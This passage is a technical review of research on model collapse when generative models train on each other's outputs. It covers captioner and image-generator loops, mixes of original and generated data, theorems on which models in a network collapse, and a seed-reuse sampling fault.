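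Temperature made little difference to where the runs ended. In tests that combined four image generators with four captioners, the choice of captioner explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the text changed at each step, and the choice of generator explained only 0.2%. This suggests that what a captioner mentions or leaves out matters more than how the generator fills the gaps, although neither choice explains most of the variation.

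Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* that even a single exchange can greatly change who appears in the images. They had a version of LLaVA describe photographs of people, with a focus on emotion or activity, and had Stable Diffusion 3.5 generate new images from the descriptions. Among happy faces in one dataset, the share that appeared female rose from 59% to 92%, and the share that appeared Asian fell from 16% to less than 1%. Among people dancing or making music in another dataset, the share that appeared female rose from 23% to 66%.

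The descriptions mostly used neutral words such as "person", which left out gender, so the image generator filled it in from its own tendencies. Some of the measured change could reflect different labelling, because a LLaVA model labelled the people in the generated images, while the labels for the original photographs came with the datasets.

Dogan and colleagues used one exchange in their large experiments because successive descriptions in short trials typically had a cosine similarity above 0.8, which suggested that the loop settles quickly. But Hintze and colleagues, who used the same model to turn text into vectors, found similarities of about 0.78 to 0.87 between successive descriptions in runs that ended very far from their first prompts. High similarity between successive descriptions therefore does not show that a loop has stopped drifting, because small changes can add up.

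Comparing each new image with the original can limit this drift. In *Learning How to Ask* (Diesendruck, Lin and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4V captioned a photograph and DALL·E 3 generated an image from the caption. GPT-4V then compared that image with the photograph and wrote a hint for improving the caption. In the paper's examples, the images from these loops stayed close to the original photograph, in one case for 20 cycles. In a loop that began with the words "a happy day", the images changed from a wedding photo session to a walk in a garden, though every image still fitted the words.

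The refined captions were slightly more useful for answering questions about photographs, with 65.2% correct compared with 63.2% for ordinary captions. But they scored slightly lower on a measure of whether their statements matched the photograph, so some of the added details may have been wrong. Both differences are small for a test on 200 samples.

In all these loops, the messages drift but the models stay the same, so restarting with the original prompt removes the drift. The training that Hu and colleagues studied changes the models themselves, so restarting does not help. The two kinds of drift can also go in opposite directions. The messages between frozen models became more alike, while a captioner trained on its own output used a wider vocabulary.

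A captioning model and an image generator that train together pass captions and images back and forth, so their training data could drift even if neither model learned anything. To measure this, researchers could let two frozen models exchange captions and images for ten generations, then train fresh copies on the final batch alone. If those copies were nearly as bad as the jointly trained pair, most of the damage would come from drift in the data, and freezing one of the models would do little to prevent it.

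## Three language models trained on a mix of original and generated data

Hu and colleagues trained a captioner and an image generator together, using no original data after the first generation. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) studies groups of language models that keep reusing some of the original data. It is the published version of the 2025 paper that reviewed how developers' models come to train on each other's output.

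### How the data are mixed

Each model has a private set of original data, and all the models share a public set. In every generation, each model also produces new examples, which go into a common pool without labels showing which model produced them. Each model therefore trains on its own output as well as the others'.

A share α of each training set comes from the pool of generated data, and the rest is original. A share β of the original data is private, and the rest is public. With three models and α and β both at 0.5, a training set is 25% private, 25% public and 50% generated, and the model being trained wrote a third of the generated part. The paper's verbal definition of β swaps public and private, but its formulas and results fit the definition given here.

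### What linear regression predicts

Vu and colleagues analysed this scheme for linear regression. In the simplest case, each model estimates a single number. Let x̂ be the models' average estimate from original data alone, and xₜ their average estimate after generation t. Then

xₜ = (1 − α)x̂ + α(xₜ₋₁ + eₜ),

where eₜ is the sampling error in the pool, with variance s². The variance of the gap between xₜ and x̂ therefore follows

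Vₜ = α²(Vₜ₋₁ + s²).

If α is below 1, the variance settles at α²s²/(1 − α²). That is a third of s² when half the data are generated, about 4 times s² at 90% and about 49 times s² at 99%. If α is 1, every generation adds s², so the variance grows in proportion to the number of generations. Reusing any original data therefore limits the error, but the limit can be high. Vu and colleagues prove the same result for models with more parameters, under a condition on how the inputs in the three kinds of data are related.

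Their analysis also explains how a model can learn something that its own data don't cover. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10. Model B has private data on it and starts at 10, while model A has none and starts at 0. In each generation, A trains only on outputs, drawn equally from the two models. B trains on the same mix of outputs and an equal amount of its original data. Ignoring random error, A moves to 5 after one generation and B falls to 7.5. After ten generations they are at 9.6 and 9.8, because B's original data keep pulling both models toward 10. If B had trained only on the outputs from the start, both models would have moved to 5 and stayed there.

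### Fifteen generations of question answering

In the main three-model experiment, the researchers used copies of OPT-350m, a larger version of the OPT-125m model that Shumailov and colleagues tested. They fine-tuned one on SciQ (physics, chemistry and biology questions), one on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and one on ARC (school science questions that need some reasoning). The public data were books from BookCorpus, which was also part of OPT's pretraining data. They ran 15 generations with 12,500 examples in each training set, and tried 0, 0.5 and 1 for both α and β.

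The table gives each model's loss on held-out questions when β is 0.5. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better.

| Model | Test | Start | Original data only (α = 0) | Half generated (α = 0.5) | Generated data only (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | SciQ | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Maths | Maths | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| ARC | ARC | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| SciQ | Maths | 3.1 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
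| ARC | Maths | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Maths | SciQ | 5.1 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| ARC | SciQ | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| SciQ | ARC | 3.3 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Maths | ARC | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

When half the training data was generated, each model kept its own skills and improved on all its peers' tasks. The SciQ model's loss on maths fell from 3.1 to 1.9 (perplexity from 22 to 7). That is close to the maths model's loss of 1.7, although the SciQ model never trained on the original maths answers. The two science models gained less from each other, probably because their subjects overlap and each began with a lower loss on the other's questions.

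When trained only on generated data, the models made most of the same gains on their peers' tasks but got worse at their own. The maths model declined most, with its perplexity on mathematics rising from 6 to 10. This decline was far less severe than that of OPT-125m, which produced lists of jackrabbits after nine generations.

One likely reason is that the models wrote their examples by completing prompts from the private datasets, so questions from the original data steered the output in every generation, even when α was 1. In the regression analysis, too, the inputs are fixed and the models regenerate only the answers. Another reason is that the models received little training. The listed settings allow 100 steps per generation with four sequences per step, or 400 sequences. Unless the researchers packed several short examples into each sequence, the models were not trained on most of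 the 12,500 examples.

It is also unclear how much mathematics the SciQ model learned. Loss measures how well a model predicts the wording of the reference answer, so a model can lower its loss considerably by picking up the recognisable style of worked solutions to school problems. The captioners similarly raised their BLEU scores by adopting their partner's phrasing. Counting correct answers would distinguish learning the mathematics from learning the style.

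The pattern held in somewhat larger models. Two Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion parameters each were trained for eight generations on data that was half generated. The science model's loss on mathematics fell from 1.8 to 1.2, and the maths model's loss on science fell from 3.5 to 2.6. Neither model's loss on its own subject changed by more than 0.1. The paper does not report the spread across repeated runs, so differences of 0.1 could be noise.

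### Original data must cover the skill

The results for other values of β show that some original data protect a model better than others. When β is 0, the original part of the training set contains only books. In a pair of OPT models trained on books alone, the science model's loss on its own questions rose from 3.3 to 4.8. The loss rose only to 3.6 when generated answers replaced half the books, and to 3.5 when they replaced all of them. In this pair, generated answers about science protected the science model better than human text on other subjects.

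Vu and colleagues conclude that setting both weights to 0.5 works best, as it did in a simulation of their regression model. The experiments support this only loosely. For the pair of 1-billion-parameter Llama models, using only private data as the original half gave a loss 0.1 lower on all four tests than splitting that half between private data and books. But none of the tests measured how well the models still handled books, where the public data would be expected to help. Vu and colleagues also tried only three values of α, so the best share of generated data could be well above or below one half.

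### The models become more alike

At the start, the gap between the best and worst of the three OPT models was 1.3 on mathematics, 1.8 on SciQ and 1.1 on ARC. After training on data that was half generated, the gap was 0.2 on each. After training on generated data only, it was 0.1 or less.

These similar gaps have different causes. With the mix, the weaker models caught up with the specialist. Without original data, the specialist also got worse, and the maths model finished with a slightly higher loss on mathematics than its two peers. A measure of homogenisation is therefore of little use without a measure of quality.

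The researchers also converted the outputs of the two 1-billion-parameter Llama models into vectors to compare them. For science questions, the average cosine similarity between the models' outputs rose from 0.73 to 0.88 after training on the mix, but fell to 0.70 with original data only. For mathematics, it rose from 0.88 to 0.93 with the mix and fell to 0.79 with original data only. Some of this rise is harmless, because two models that both learn the right answer will write similar things. Comparing only the questions that both models get wrong would show whether they also learn to make the same mistakes.

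### The word "small" with some original captions

The earlier example, in which two models copy the frequency of the word "small" from each other's captions, shows how far a small share of original data can go. Suppose each of the n captions in a listener's training set is original with probability m, and otherwise comes from the speaker. The word appears in a share p₀ of original captions and p of the speaker's, so a random training caption contains it with probability

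r = mp₀ + (1 − m)p.

The listener's new frequency has mean r and variance r(1 − r)/n. If V is the speaker's expected squared distance from p₀, the listener's is

(1 − m)²(1 − 1/n)V + p₀(1 − p₀)/n.

In the long run the two are equal, which gives

V = [p₀(1 − p₀)/n] / [1 − (1 − m)²(1 − 1/n)].

The table again uses a p₀ of 20% and 100 captions per handover. Variety is the expected value of p(1 − p), as a share of its original value.

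| Original captions | Long-run standard deviation | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.23 | 66% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 95% |
| 50% | 0.05 | 99% |
| All | 0.04 | 99% |

With 10% original captions, the word's frequency fluctuates about twice as widely as in a model trained on 100 original captions, but stays around 20%. If the word disappears from the speaker's captions, it has an 87% chance of returning at the next handover.

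The number of original captions matters more than their share. When m is small, V is close to p₀(1 − p₀)/(2mn + 1), where mn is the average number of original captions per handover. Ten original captions keep the frequency about as stable in a set of 15,000 captions as in a set of 100. They are much less effective at preserving rare words. If a word that occurs in one original caption in 1,000 disappears from the speaker's output, ten original captions give it only a 1% chance of returning at each handover.

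*Model non-collapse* (2025) covers the general case of estimating how often each item on a list occurs, and finds that training avoids collapse under all the accepted definitions if the share of real samples stays above zero. The calculation for "small" also assumes fresh original captions at every handover. If the models reuse ten stored captions and only one contains the word, its frequency is pulled towards 10%, not 20%. *From Collapse to Improvement* makes the same distinction between sampling real data from the full original distribution and reusing a fixed sample.

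Sampling error is also the easiest problem for original data to fix. A bias that each model repeats is harder to remove. Suppose each listener uses "small" one percentage point more often than its training data would justify. The word's frequency then settles at 1/m percentage points too high, where m is the fraction of captions that are original. The error is 2 points if half the captions are original and 10 points if a tenth are.

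A small share of original data also fails to keep two models distinct. Suppose "small" appears in 20% of A's original captions and 60% of B's, and each model trains on a share m of its own original captions, with the rest coming from its partner's output. The long-run gap between them is m/(2 − m) times the original gap. At 10% original captions, A uses the word in 39% of its captions and B in 41%. Even at 50%, only a third of the gap remains, with A at 33% and B at 47%. By this arithmetic, the replay in the captioning game was too weak to preserve either style, because it gave an original caption a twentieth of the weight of a new one.

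### Keeping everything

Accumulation kept the error from rising in the story experiments, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that it also limits the error in linear regression. If c is the first model's error, the error after n generations is

c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times c. When each generation's data replace the last, the error is cn. After ten generations, that makes 1.55c with accumulation and 10c with replacement.

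The terms in the sum are squared because the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the stored data when it arrives. Its random error therefore moves the estimate by 1/i as much as it would if the batch were the whole training set, and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error. The error would rise without limit if the training set grew at the same pace but contained only the newest model's output. The terms would then not be squared, and the error would be about 2.9c after ten generations.

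The same reasoning applies to the word "small". If the models keep every batch of 100 captions, starting with an original one, the standard deviation of the word's frequency never exceeds about 0.05. If each handover used only 100 captions, about 37% of them would have to be original to achieve the same limit. Accumulation works because the training set retains the original captions and the early generated batches, which are still close to the original data. The drawback is that the training set grows with every generation.

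Experiments with larger models gave mostly similar results. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models that generate the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, accumulation kept the error roughly level for eight generations. For models trained on photographs of faces, the error kept rising with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also note that Martínez and colleagues had seen image quality fall quickly despite accumulation, with a different kind of model and a much smaller dataset, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

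### How much original data is enough

Researchers disagree about how much real data is needed to prevent collapse. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Bertrand and colleagues argued in 2023 that error stays bounded if the share of real data never falls below some positive level and other conditions hold. Dohmatob and colleagues argued in 2024 that collapse generally persists unless the share of synthetic data shrinks towards zero. Under accumulation, the share of real data shrinks towards zero, but the error still stays bounded.

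These claims conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different kinds of failure. Suppose a share g of the training data is generated and wrong by a fixed amount δ. With unlimited data, a model that estimates a simple average is off by gδ, so its squared error is g²δ². This error doesn't grow, which meets Bertrand and colleagues' criterion. But more data of the same kind will never remove it, which is what Dohmatob and colleagues mean by collapse. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that a similar floor exists for a standard training method.

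Adding generated data can still help when original data is scarce. Suppose an estimate from original data has variance v and one from generated data has bias δ. If the generated data gets weight g, the expected squared error is (1 − g)²v + g²δ², ignoring random error in the generated data. This is lowest at g = v/(v + δ²). With less original data, v is larger and generated data helps more. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) derives a similar U-shaped curve for more general models, with an optimum that depends on how much the real and synthetic data differ. But it covers only one round of training, and in a loop δ can grow as the models drift. For loops that collect new real data at each step, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives an optimal weight for that data and a threshold above which it prevents collapse.

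*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) derives a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability, but calls the exact minimum ratio an open question. It concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied. The earlier analysis used a measure of distance that shrinks as the number of possible outputs grows, so even very different distributions could look close.

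The theorem's ratio of human to generated data is sufficient, but it can be far higher than a loop needs. Suppose two possible outputs are equally common in human data, and the models sample at a temperature of 0.5, which makes whichever output a model already favours more common still. Even with no training error, the theorem requires more than 16 human examples for every generated one. Solving the same equations directly for this case shows that any ratio above one is enough. Below one, the models come to favour one of the outputs. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, any positive ratio works. The amount of original data a loop needs therefore depends heavily on how the models sample.

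### Human captions in recaptioned datasets

Developers of image generators face a similar choice when they use a model to rewrite the captions in their training data. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, reports that DALL·E 3, which OpenAI released in 2023, was trained on 95% generated captions and 5% original ones. The team had tested 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% generated captions, and dropped the 65% version midway because it was far behind. Among the other three, a larger share of generated captions always gave a higher CLIP score.

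They kept some original captions because human captions vary more in style. If a captioner starts every caption with "a" or always ends with a full stop, an image generator trained on its captions may come to depend on that pattern and handle ordinary prompts badly. The human captions were not necessarily more accurate, since many came from web alt-text.

*MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 20% original and 80% generated captions for images that have both. The generated captions come in short, medium and long versions. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) sets no fixed ratio for its web images but scores how well each original caption matches its picture. Captions that score above 0.65 stay in the dataset. For scores between 0.30 and 0.65, a model improves the caption using both the picture and the original text, which helps to preserve names. Below 0.30, the model writes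 a new caption.

Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, trained their image generator only on long generated captions, with no human captions. An early version did badly on short prompts, scoring 0.17 on the GenEval test, while a version trained only on short generated captions scored 0.47. When a language model expanded the prompts first, the long-caption version scored 0.73 and the short-caption version 0.60. Matching the prompts to the training captions therefore solved the length problem without human captions. The choice of captioning model also had a large effect on the results.

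These shares of 0% to 20% are poor guides for a pair of models that take turns as teacher. The developers recaptioned their images with a captioner that did not then learn from the image generator, so errors could not build up from one generation to the next. Most of the pictures were also original, and the MOSS-Image team removed the images that its detector identified as AI-generated. Zeng and colleagues found that removing either the real or the generated images lowered at least one test score, so generated pictures can be useful too. *MONET* (2026) describes a model whose training began with 75% synthetic data, which the developers cut to 50% and then to 30%.

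## Which models collapse depends on who learns from whom

A model trained mostly on original data can still get steadily worse if it also learns from a model that receives no original data. Vu and colleagues analysed groups in which every model learns from all the others. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) allow any pattern of who learns from whom and prove a rule for which models collapse.

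### Suppliers, learners and stable sources

A diagram can show which models learn from which. Each model is a node, and an arrow from one model to another means that the first supplies training data to the second. A model that trains on its own output has an arrow to itself. A node with no incoming arrows never changes, so it is a stable source, which can be a frozen model or a supply of original data.

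In each round, every supplier generates data using its parameters from the round before, and every learner trains on what it receives. Collapse is measured by dividing a learner's error after t rounds by the error that the same training procedure would produce from the same number of original examples. The model collapses if this ratio has no upper limit as t grows. A model whose ratio levels off at 50 has not collapsed under this definition.

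A learner collapses if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source. Every model downstream of that learner collapses too, even if it also receives original data. All other models avoid collapse. Wu and colleagues prove this for linear regression and, when training sets are very large, for a wider class of methods that includes logistic regression.

### Repeated averaging with fresh errors

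The reason is easiest to see when each model estimates a single number whose true value is zero. If model i gets a share wᵢⱼ of its data from supplier j, its new estimate is

xᵢ(t) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t − 1) + eᵢ(t).

The sum is a weighted average of the suppliers' previous estimates. The last term is new sampling error, and its variance s² equals the expected squared error of a model trained on the same number of original examples.

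We can find out how long old errors last by tracing a random example from a model's training set to its supplier, then a random example from that supplier's training set to its own supplier, and so on. Each step back adds another round of sampling error. If every such trace is certain to reach a stable source, it stops there, and errors from long ago have almost no influence.

Tracing back through a model's teachers may lead to a group of models that learn only from one another. The trace then never leaves the group, and errors from every earlier round still affect the models. Averaging makes the models more alike, but nothing pulls their common average back towards the true value, so it drifts further with every round.

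### Four loops for two models

The table applies the rule to models A and B. The ratios follow from the formula above, assuming that both models start with equally accurate estimates, update at the same time and receive fresh original data in each round.

| Loop | Which models collapse | Long-run error ratio, 50% original data | Long-run error ratio, 10% original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither receives original data | Both | No limit | No limit |
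| Both receive original data | Neither | 1.3 for both | 5.3 for both |
| Only A receives original data, and they exchange outputs | Neither | A 1.7, B 2.7 | A 9.5, B 10.5 |
| A is frozen, and B trains only on A's output | Neither | B 2.0 | B 2.0 |

Without original data, each copy adds s² to the error, so the ratio after t rounds is t + 1, or 51 after 50 rounds. If the models take strict turns, each round adds two copies to a single chain and the ratio rises about twice as fast. In one of the simulations by Wu and colleagues, the error ratio of a closed pair that updated simultaneously for 50 rounds rose in a straight line.

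When only A receives original data, B still gets some of the benefit through A's output. If m is the original share of A's training data, A's ratio settles at

[1 + (1 − m)²] / [1 − (1 − m)²],

and B's is higher by 1. A frozen A has no such feedback. It keeps the error s² from its first training, and B adds a fresh s² to that same error each time, so B's ratio stays at 2. The share of original data is irrelevant in this loop because B receives none.

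Two captioning models that learn from each other need original captions, not just original photographs, to avoid collapse. In the regression proof, a closed pair collapses even when the inputs are real and fixed and the models generate only the outputs. In captioning, the photographs are the inputs and the captions are the outputs. In the captioning game of Matsui and colleagues, replay almost certainly gave both models some original captions, which puts the pair in the second row of the table.

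A frozen model also has to supply the part of the data that would otherwise drift. In Gao and Li's analysis, freezing the text model did not protect the image model because the text model supplied only texts, so the image model's images still came only from itself. The same was true of the pictures in Hu and colleagues' frozen-partner experiment. Gao and Li also prove that randomly adding new texts from outside keeps the text model's diversity above a positive minimum, as one would expect from a stable source of texts.

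### One bad supplier and one extra arrow

Wu and colleagues give an example with five nodes. Node 1 is a source of original data, and models 3, 4 and 5 train only on one another's output. Model 2 trains on original data from node 1 and on the output of model 5. Models 3, 4 and 5 collapse because they have no stable source. Model 2 collapses because it trains on model 5's output, and it would do so even if 99% of its data were original.

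It could take a very long time, though. If model 5 supplies a tenth of model 2's data, only a hundredth of model 5's squared error carries over. Independent errors partly cancel, so by the averaging formula the error ratios in the closed group rise by about a third per round. Model 2's error would then take roughly 300 rounds to double.

In another example, model 1 is frozen, models 2 to 5 each train on the output of every lower-numbered model, and model 3 also receives original data. None of them collapses. If model 1 instead trains on model 2's output, all five collapse, because models 1 and 2 now learn only from each other and models 3, 4 and 5 all learn from them. By the same rule, giving either model 1 or model 2 a fixed share of original data would prevent all five from collapsing.

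The researchers simulated both versions with linear regression, using 1,000 examples per arrow and 50 rounds. Every error ratio stayed below 5 without the extra arrow, but with it the ratios rose roughly linearly and the highest passed 80. The averaging formula gives only about 51 for the closed pair after 50 rounds, so the highest ratio must belong to a model further downstream. Such a model has a benchmark that is harder to match, because it has more suppliers and trains on more data. Model 5, for example, trains on 4,000 examples per round, so its ratio can be higher than model 1's even if its actual error is lower.

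Logistic regression gave the same pattern, as did a harder regression problem in which the fitting procedure may miss the best solution.

Wu and colleagues then tried the two diagrams on image generators called GANs (generative adversarial networks), which learn by competing against a network that separates real images from generated ones. They used 5,000 images per arrow and ran 50 rounds on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), comparing each model's FID with its benchmark's. On both datasets, the FID ratio fell at first and then levelled off without the extra arrow, but rose with it.

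The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the GANs do not train on FID and each starts from its parameters in the previous round. Captioners also continue from their existing parameters, which makes the result more relevant to them. But the experiments on both datasets use the same two diagrams, and the paper reports no repeated runs for the GANs, so this is weak evidence that the rule holds for neural networks in general.

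### Models with different original data

The theorem assumes that all the models have the same target distribution, but a COCO captioner and a CC3M captioner have different ones. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) works through an example with two models whose original data differ. The best estimate is 1 for A's data and −1 for B's. Each model gives its partner's latest estimate the same weight as its own data, and A settles at 1/3 and B at −1/3.

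This outcome is stable because any small deviation from it halves each round. But each model ends up two thirds of a unit from the best estimate for its own data, and a third of the original gap between the models remains. The same fraction of the gap remained in the earlier calculation for the word "small", where two models each trained on 50% original captions.

In the other two loops without collapse, B does worse. If only A receives original data, both models settle at 1, because nothing represents B's data any more. The same happens if A is frozen and B trains only on A's output. A CC3M captioner in B's position would end up with COCO's caption style and the COCO model's mistakes. It would lose what was specific to its own data without collapsing in the theorem's sense.

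The captioning game fits this account. Both models used replay, so the diagram gives no reason to expect unlimited error, but without the acceptance test both still lost much of their original style. The theorem does not cover the acceptance test because it assumes that learners train on plain samples of their suppliers' output.

Wei and colleagues also tested four pretrained image generators on CIFAR-10. One trained on all ten classes, and the others on only two or three each, such as cats and deer. As the share of generated data increased, the connected models' outputs generally became more alike. In a separate test, all four had the full dataset and therefore the same target, but FID still got worse as the generated share rose. They ran each CIFAR-10 setting only once because of the cost.

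### Shrinking shares and short loops

Each arrow in the theorem must supply at least a fixed minimum share of the learner's data in every round. Otherwise, the error may keep growing despite a path from a stable source. Suppose both models receive fresh original data, but its share in round t is only 1/t (a half in round 2, a tenth in round 10). The error then grows by about a third of s² per round, and the ratio reaches about 17 after 50 rounds.

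Accumulation avoids this growth because it keeps the early batches. Wu and colleagues can represent accumulation over a fixed number of rounds by drawing each past generation as a separate node that eventually stops changing.

A bad supplier can also become harmless if its share of a model's data shrinks over time. Suppose a closed group supplies a share 1/t of the model's data at step t. The group's squared error grows in proportion to t, but only 1/t² of it carries over to the model, so the group's contribution to the model's squared error falls as 1/t.

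The rule also describes the limit of infinitely many rounds, while real loops stop. After ten rounds, the ratio for a closed pair is 11. If only A receives original data, at a share of 10%, B's ratio is about 7 after ten rounds and eventually approaches 10.5. A ten-round experiment with noisy measurements might not show which loop will level off. A developer who plans to stop after ten rounds may care more about the size of the error at that point than about its eventual limit.

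### Bounded errors can still be large

The collapse criterion depends on a ratio, which can be a poor guide to how bad a model is. In the example by Wei and colleagues, A's squared error relative to its own data is about 0.44. If A trains on 10,000 examples with a variance of 1, a model trained on equally many original examples would have an error of 0.0001, so A's ratio is over 4,000. The ratio stays at that level, which means A has not collapsed. More data would raise the ratio further, because the benchmark model's error would shrink while A's bias remained.

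The opposite can happen when training sets grow quickly. The proof of collapse doesn't cover this case because it applies only if training sets grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Xu and colleagues describe repeated training as a random walk whose step size depends on the sample size and is zero if samples are infinite. If a closed pair doubles its data in each round, its error never exceeds twice the starting value. But the benchmark error halves each round, so the ratio of the pair's error to the benchmark error passes 2,000 by the tenth round.

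The ratio can also fail to show a complete loss of variety. When two models copy the word "small" from each other's captions, its frequency always stays between zero and one. With 100 captions per handover, the expected squared error is therefore at most 100 times the benchmark, even after the word has disappeared or entered every caption. The general theorem avoids this cap by letting the size of the training sets go to infinity before the number of rounds does.

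A stable model can still be a poor source of training data. The proof that a model avoids collapse assumes that no supplier is far less accurate than the others when all train on original data. If one supplier had far fewer examples, Wu and colleagues would expect the models that learn from it to collapse, regardless of who learns from whom. The proofs also assume that errors are random and average out over enough examples. A frozen captioner that always calls a frisbee a bat is stable, but its error won't average out, however much of its output a learner trains on.

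Finally, the averaging formula assumes that a supplier's error never grows as it passes to a learner. Wei and colleagues allow for models that amplify errors. They define a gain as the factor by which a disturbance in one model can grow or shrink in passing to the other. Under standard mathematical conditions, they prove that a pair returns to its stable point after a small disturbance if the product of the two gains is below 1.

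Suppose each model doubles any deviation in the generated part of its training data. If a share m of the data is original, each model's gain is 2(1 − m), so deviations shrink only if more than half the data is original. The threshold is the same in the earlier example of two equally common outputs and models that sample at a temperature of 0.5. With only 10% original data, a small deviation would at first grow by 80% every round, even though both models have a direct arrow from a stable source.

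## Larger groups of models, and a sampling fault that looks like collapse

A developer with a fixed amount of text can train one model on all of it or divide it among several models that then learn from one another. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared these options over ten generations. They use "model collapse" to mean a decline in performance when models train on generated output.

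They took about 800,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, divided it into equal parts that did not overlap, and fine-tuned a copy of OPT-125m on each part. The groups had 1, 2, 4 or 16 models. They also ran the experiment with GPT-2, which is about the same size. After the first generation, each cycle had three steps:

1. Each model reads 128-token passages from its own part of the original text and writes a 128-token continuation of each.
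2. The researchers pool all the continuations and shuffle them.
3. Each model trains on an equal share of the pool.

The total amount of text stays the same, so each model in a group of 16 trains on a sixteenth as much text as a model on its own. The models no longer train on the original text, but their prompts still come from it, and the researchers used held-out original text to choose which version of each model to keep.

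The researchers measured each group by its average perplexity on other held-out Wikipedia text. A single model did best over the first few generations, but a group of four had the lowest average perplexity over all ten. The best number of models rose with the length of the loop and was still rising when the researchers extended the loop to 20 generations.

These averages include the early generations, so they lag behind changes in performance. Suppose a single model starts at a perplexity of 30 and gets worse by 3 per generation, while a group of four starts at 36 and gets worse by 1. The single model is worse from the fifth generation, but its running average is worse only from the eighth. A developer who cares about the final models might therefore prefer a larger group than the one with the best average.

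Using more models slowed the decline but did not stop it. In joint training of a captioner and an image generator, by contrast, adding a trainable model made things worse, but the added model's output also replaced human captions or photographs.

### Larger models, original text and temperature

With GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters), the best number of models over ten generations rose from 4 to 16. A single larger model started with lower perplexity but deteriorated sharply in later generations. In groups of 16, larger models did better than smaller ones.

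More text had the opposite effect, lowering the best number of models for a given model size when Hodel and West used all 2.1 million tokens of the dataset. Extra text makes each model's share less scarce in a larger group, but it also benefits a single model. Neither 4 nor 16 models is therefore a general recommendation.

The researchers also tried adding 10% fresh original text in each generation and sampling at temperatures of 0.5, 1 and 2. Their results agreed with earlier findings that original data and more varied output can reduce the decline, but the number of models had a larger effect. They tested only one share of original text, so it is unclear how adding models compares with adding a larger share.

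### Smaller training sets or different models?

Dividing the text among the models leaves each with fewer examples to learn from, which explains why large groups start badly. But models that learn from different text make different mistakes, and together they may represent the original data better than one model can. Hodel and West give the example of data in two separate clusters. Two bell curves, one for each cluster, can fit such data better than a single curve stretched over both.

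Reduced sampling error can't explain the benefit. Suppose M models split N examples equally, and each estimates one number from its N/M examples. If a single example has variance σ², each model's new error has variance Mσ²/N. Averaging the M independent errors reduces the variance to σ²/N, the same as for one model trained on all N examples. The group's average therefore drifts as fast as a single model, and each member also has its own error around that average.

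In the main runs, the researchers generated text with beam search, which keeps track of the five most probable partial continuations and returns the most probable complete one. The resulting text is much more predictable than human writing. Because beam search doesn't choose words at random, any damage comes from systematic bias in the output or from the training itself.

Hodel and West explain the results with a quantity they call effective data quality, based on

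δ = d(data, original) − d(model, original),

where d is a distance between probability distributions. If δ is negative, the training data are closer to the original distribution than the model is, and training on them should help. The same generated text can therefore improve a weak model and harm a strong one. A single model that has learned from all the original text starts closer to it and has more to lose.

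They present this as a heuristic, and it ignores the direction of the errors. Suppose the right value is 0, a model's estimate is −1 and the generated data average 2. Then δ is 1, which classes the data as harmful, but moving the estimate a third of the way towards that average would bring it to exactly 0. Different models can correct each other in this way even when none is very accurate.

Several smaller experiments tried to separate the effects of data size, number of models and differences between models:

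| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| One model trained on smaller or larger amounts of its own output | Similar perplexity |
| One model, or two identical models that each train on the full amount of text | A second identical model did not prevent the decline |
| Two models that start with the same part of the text, or with different parts | Different parts gave lower perplexity |
| Two models of the same family, or one OPT-125m and one GPT-2 | The mixed pair gave lower perplexity |

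The first two results suggest that neither smaller training sets nor extra models are enough by themselves. The third suggests that differences between the models matter, but the pair trained on different parts of the original text had also seen twice as much of it in total. The best evidence for two peers comes from the mixed pair, OPT-125m and GPT-2. All the models started with the same text, and each of these two did better with the other as a partner than with a copy of itself. One family being the better teacher would not explain why both did better.

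Two other controls make the main result harder to interpret. A fresh OPT-125m trained on the 16-model group's output did about as well as one trained on the single model's output. The group's text was therefore not much better as training data in general, so part of the difference must depend on the state of the models trained on it.

The other control tested for overfitting, in which a model fits its training text so closely that it predicts new text less well. A single OPT-125m that kept training on the original text got worse by about as much as one that trained on its own output, so much of what Hodel and West count as collapse in that model could have happened without any generated text. GPT-2 got worse by more when it trained on its own output. Hodel and West conclude that overfitting contributes to the decline but doesn't fully explain it.

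The measure of diversity is also just the number of models. The formula, borrowed from ecology, gives a group of 16 equally weighted models a diversity of 16 however similar they are. After the first generation, all the models train on random shares of the same pool, so they could become nearly identical without changing the score.

### How a reused seed can spread a phrase

Groups of models can also appear to collapse because of the software that samples their text. A computer generates "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. Researchers often fix the seed so that others can repeat their experiments. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that fixing the seed in vLLM, a program for running language models, can cause a rapid loss of diversity if every prompt in a batch gets the same seed and every generation reuses it.

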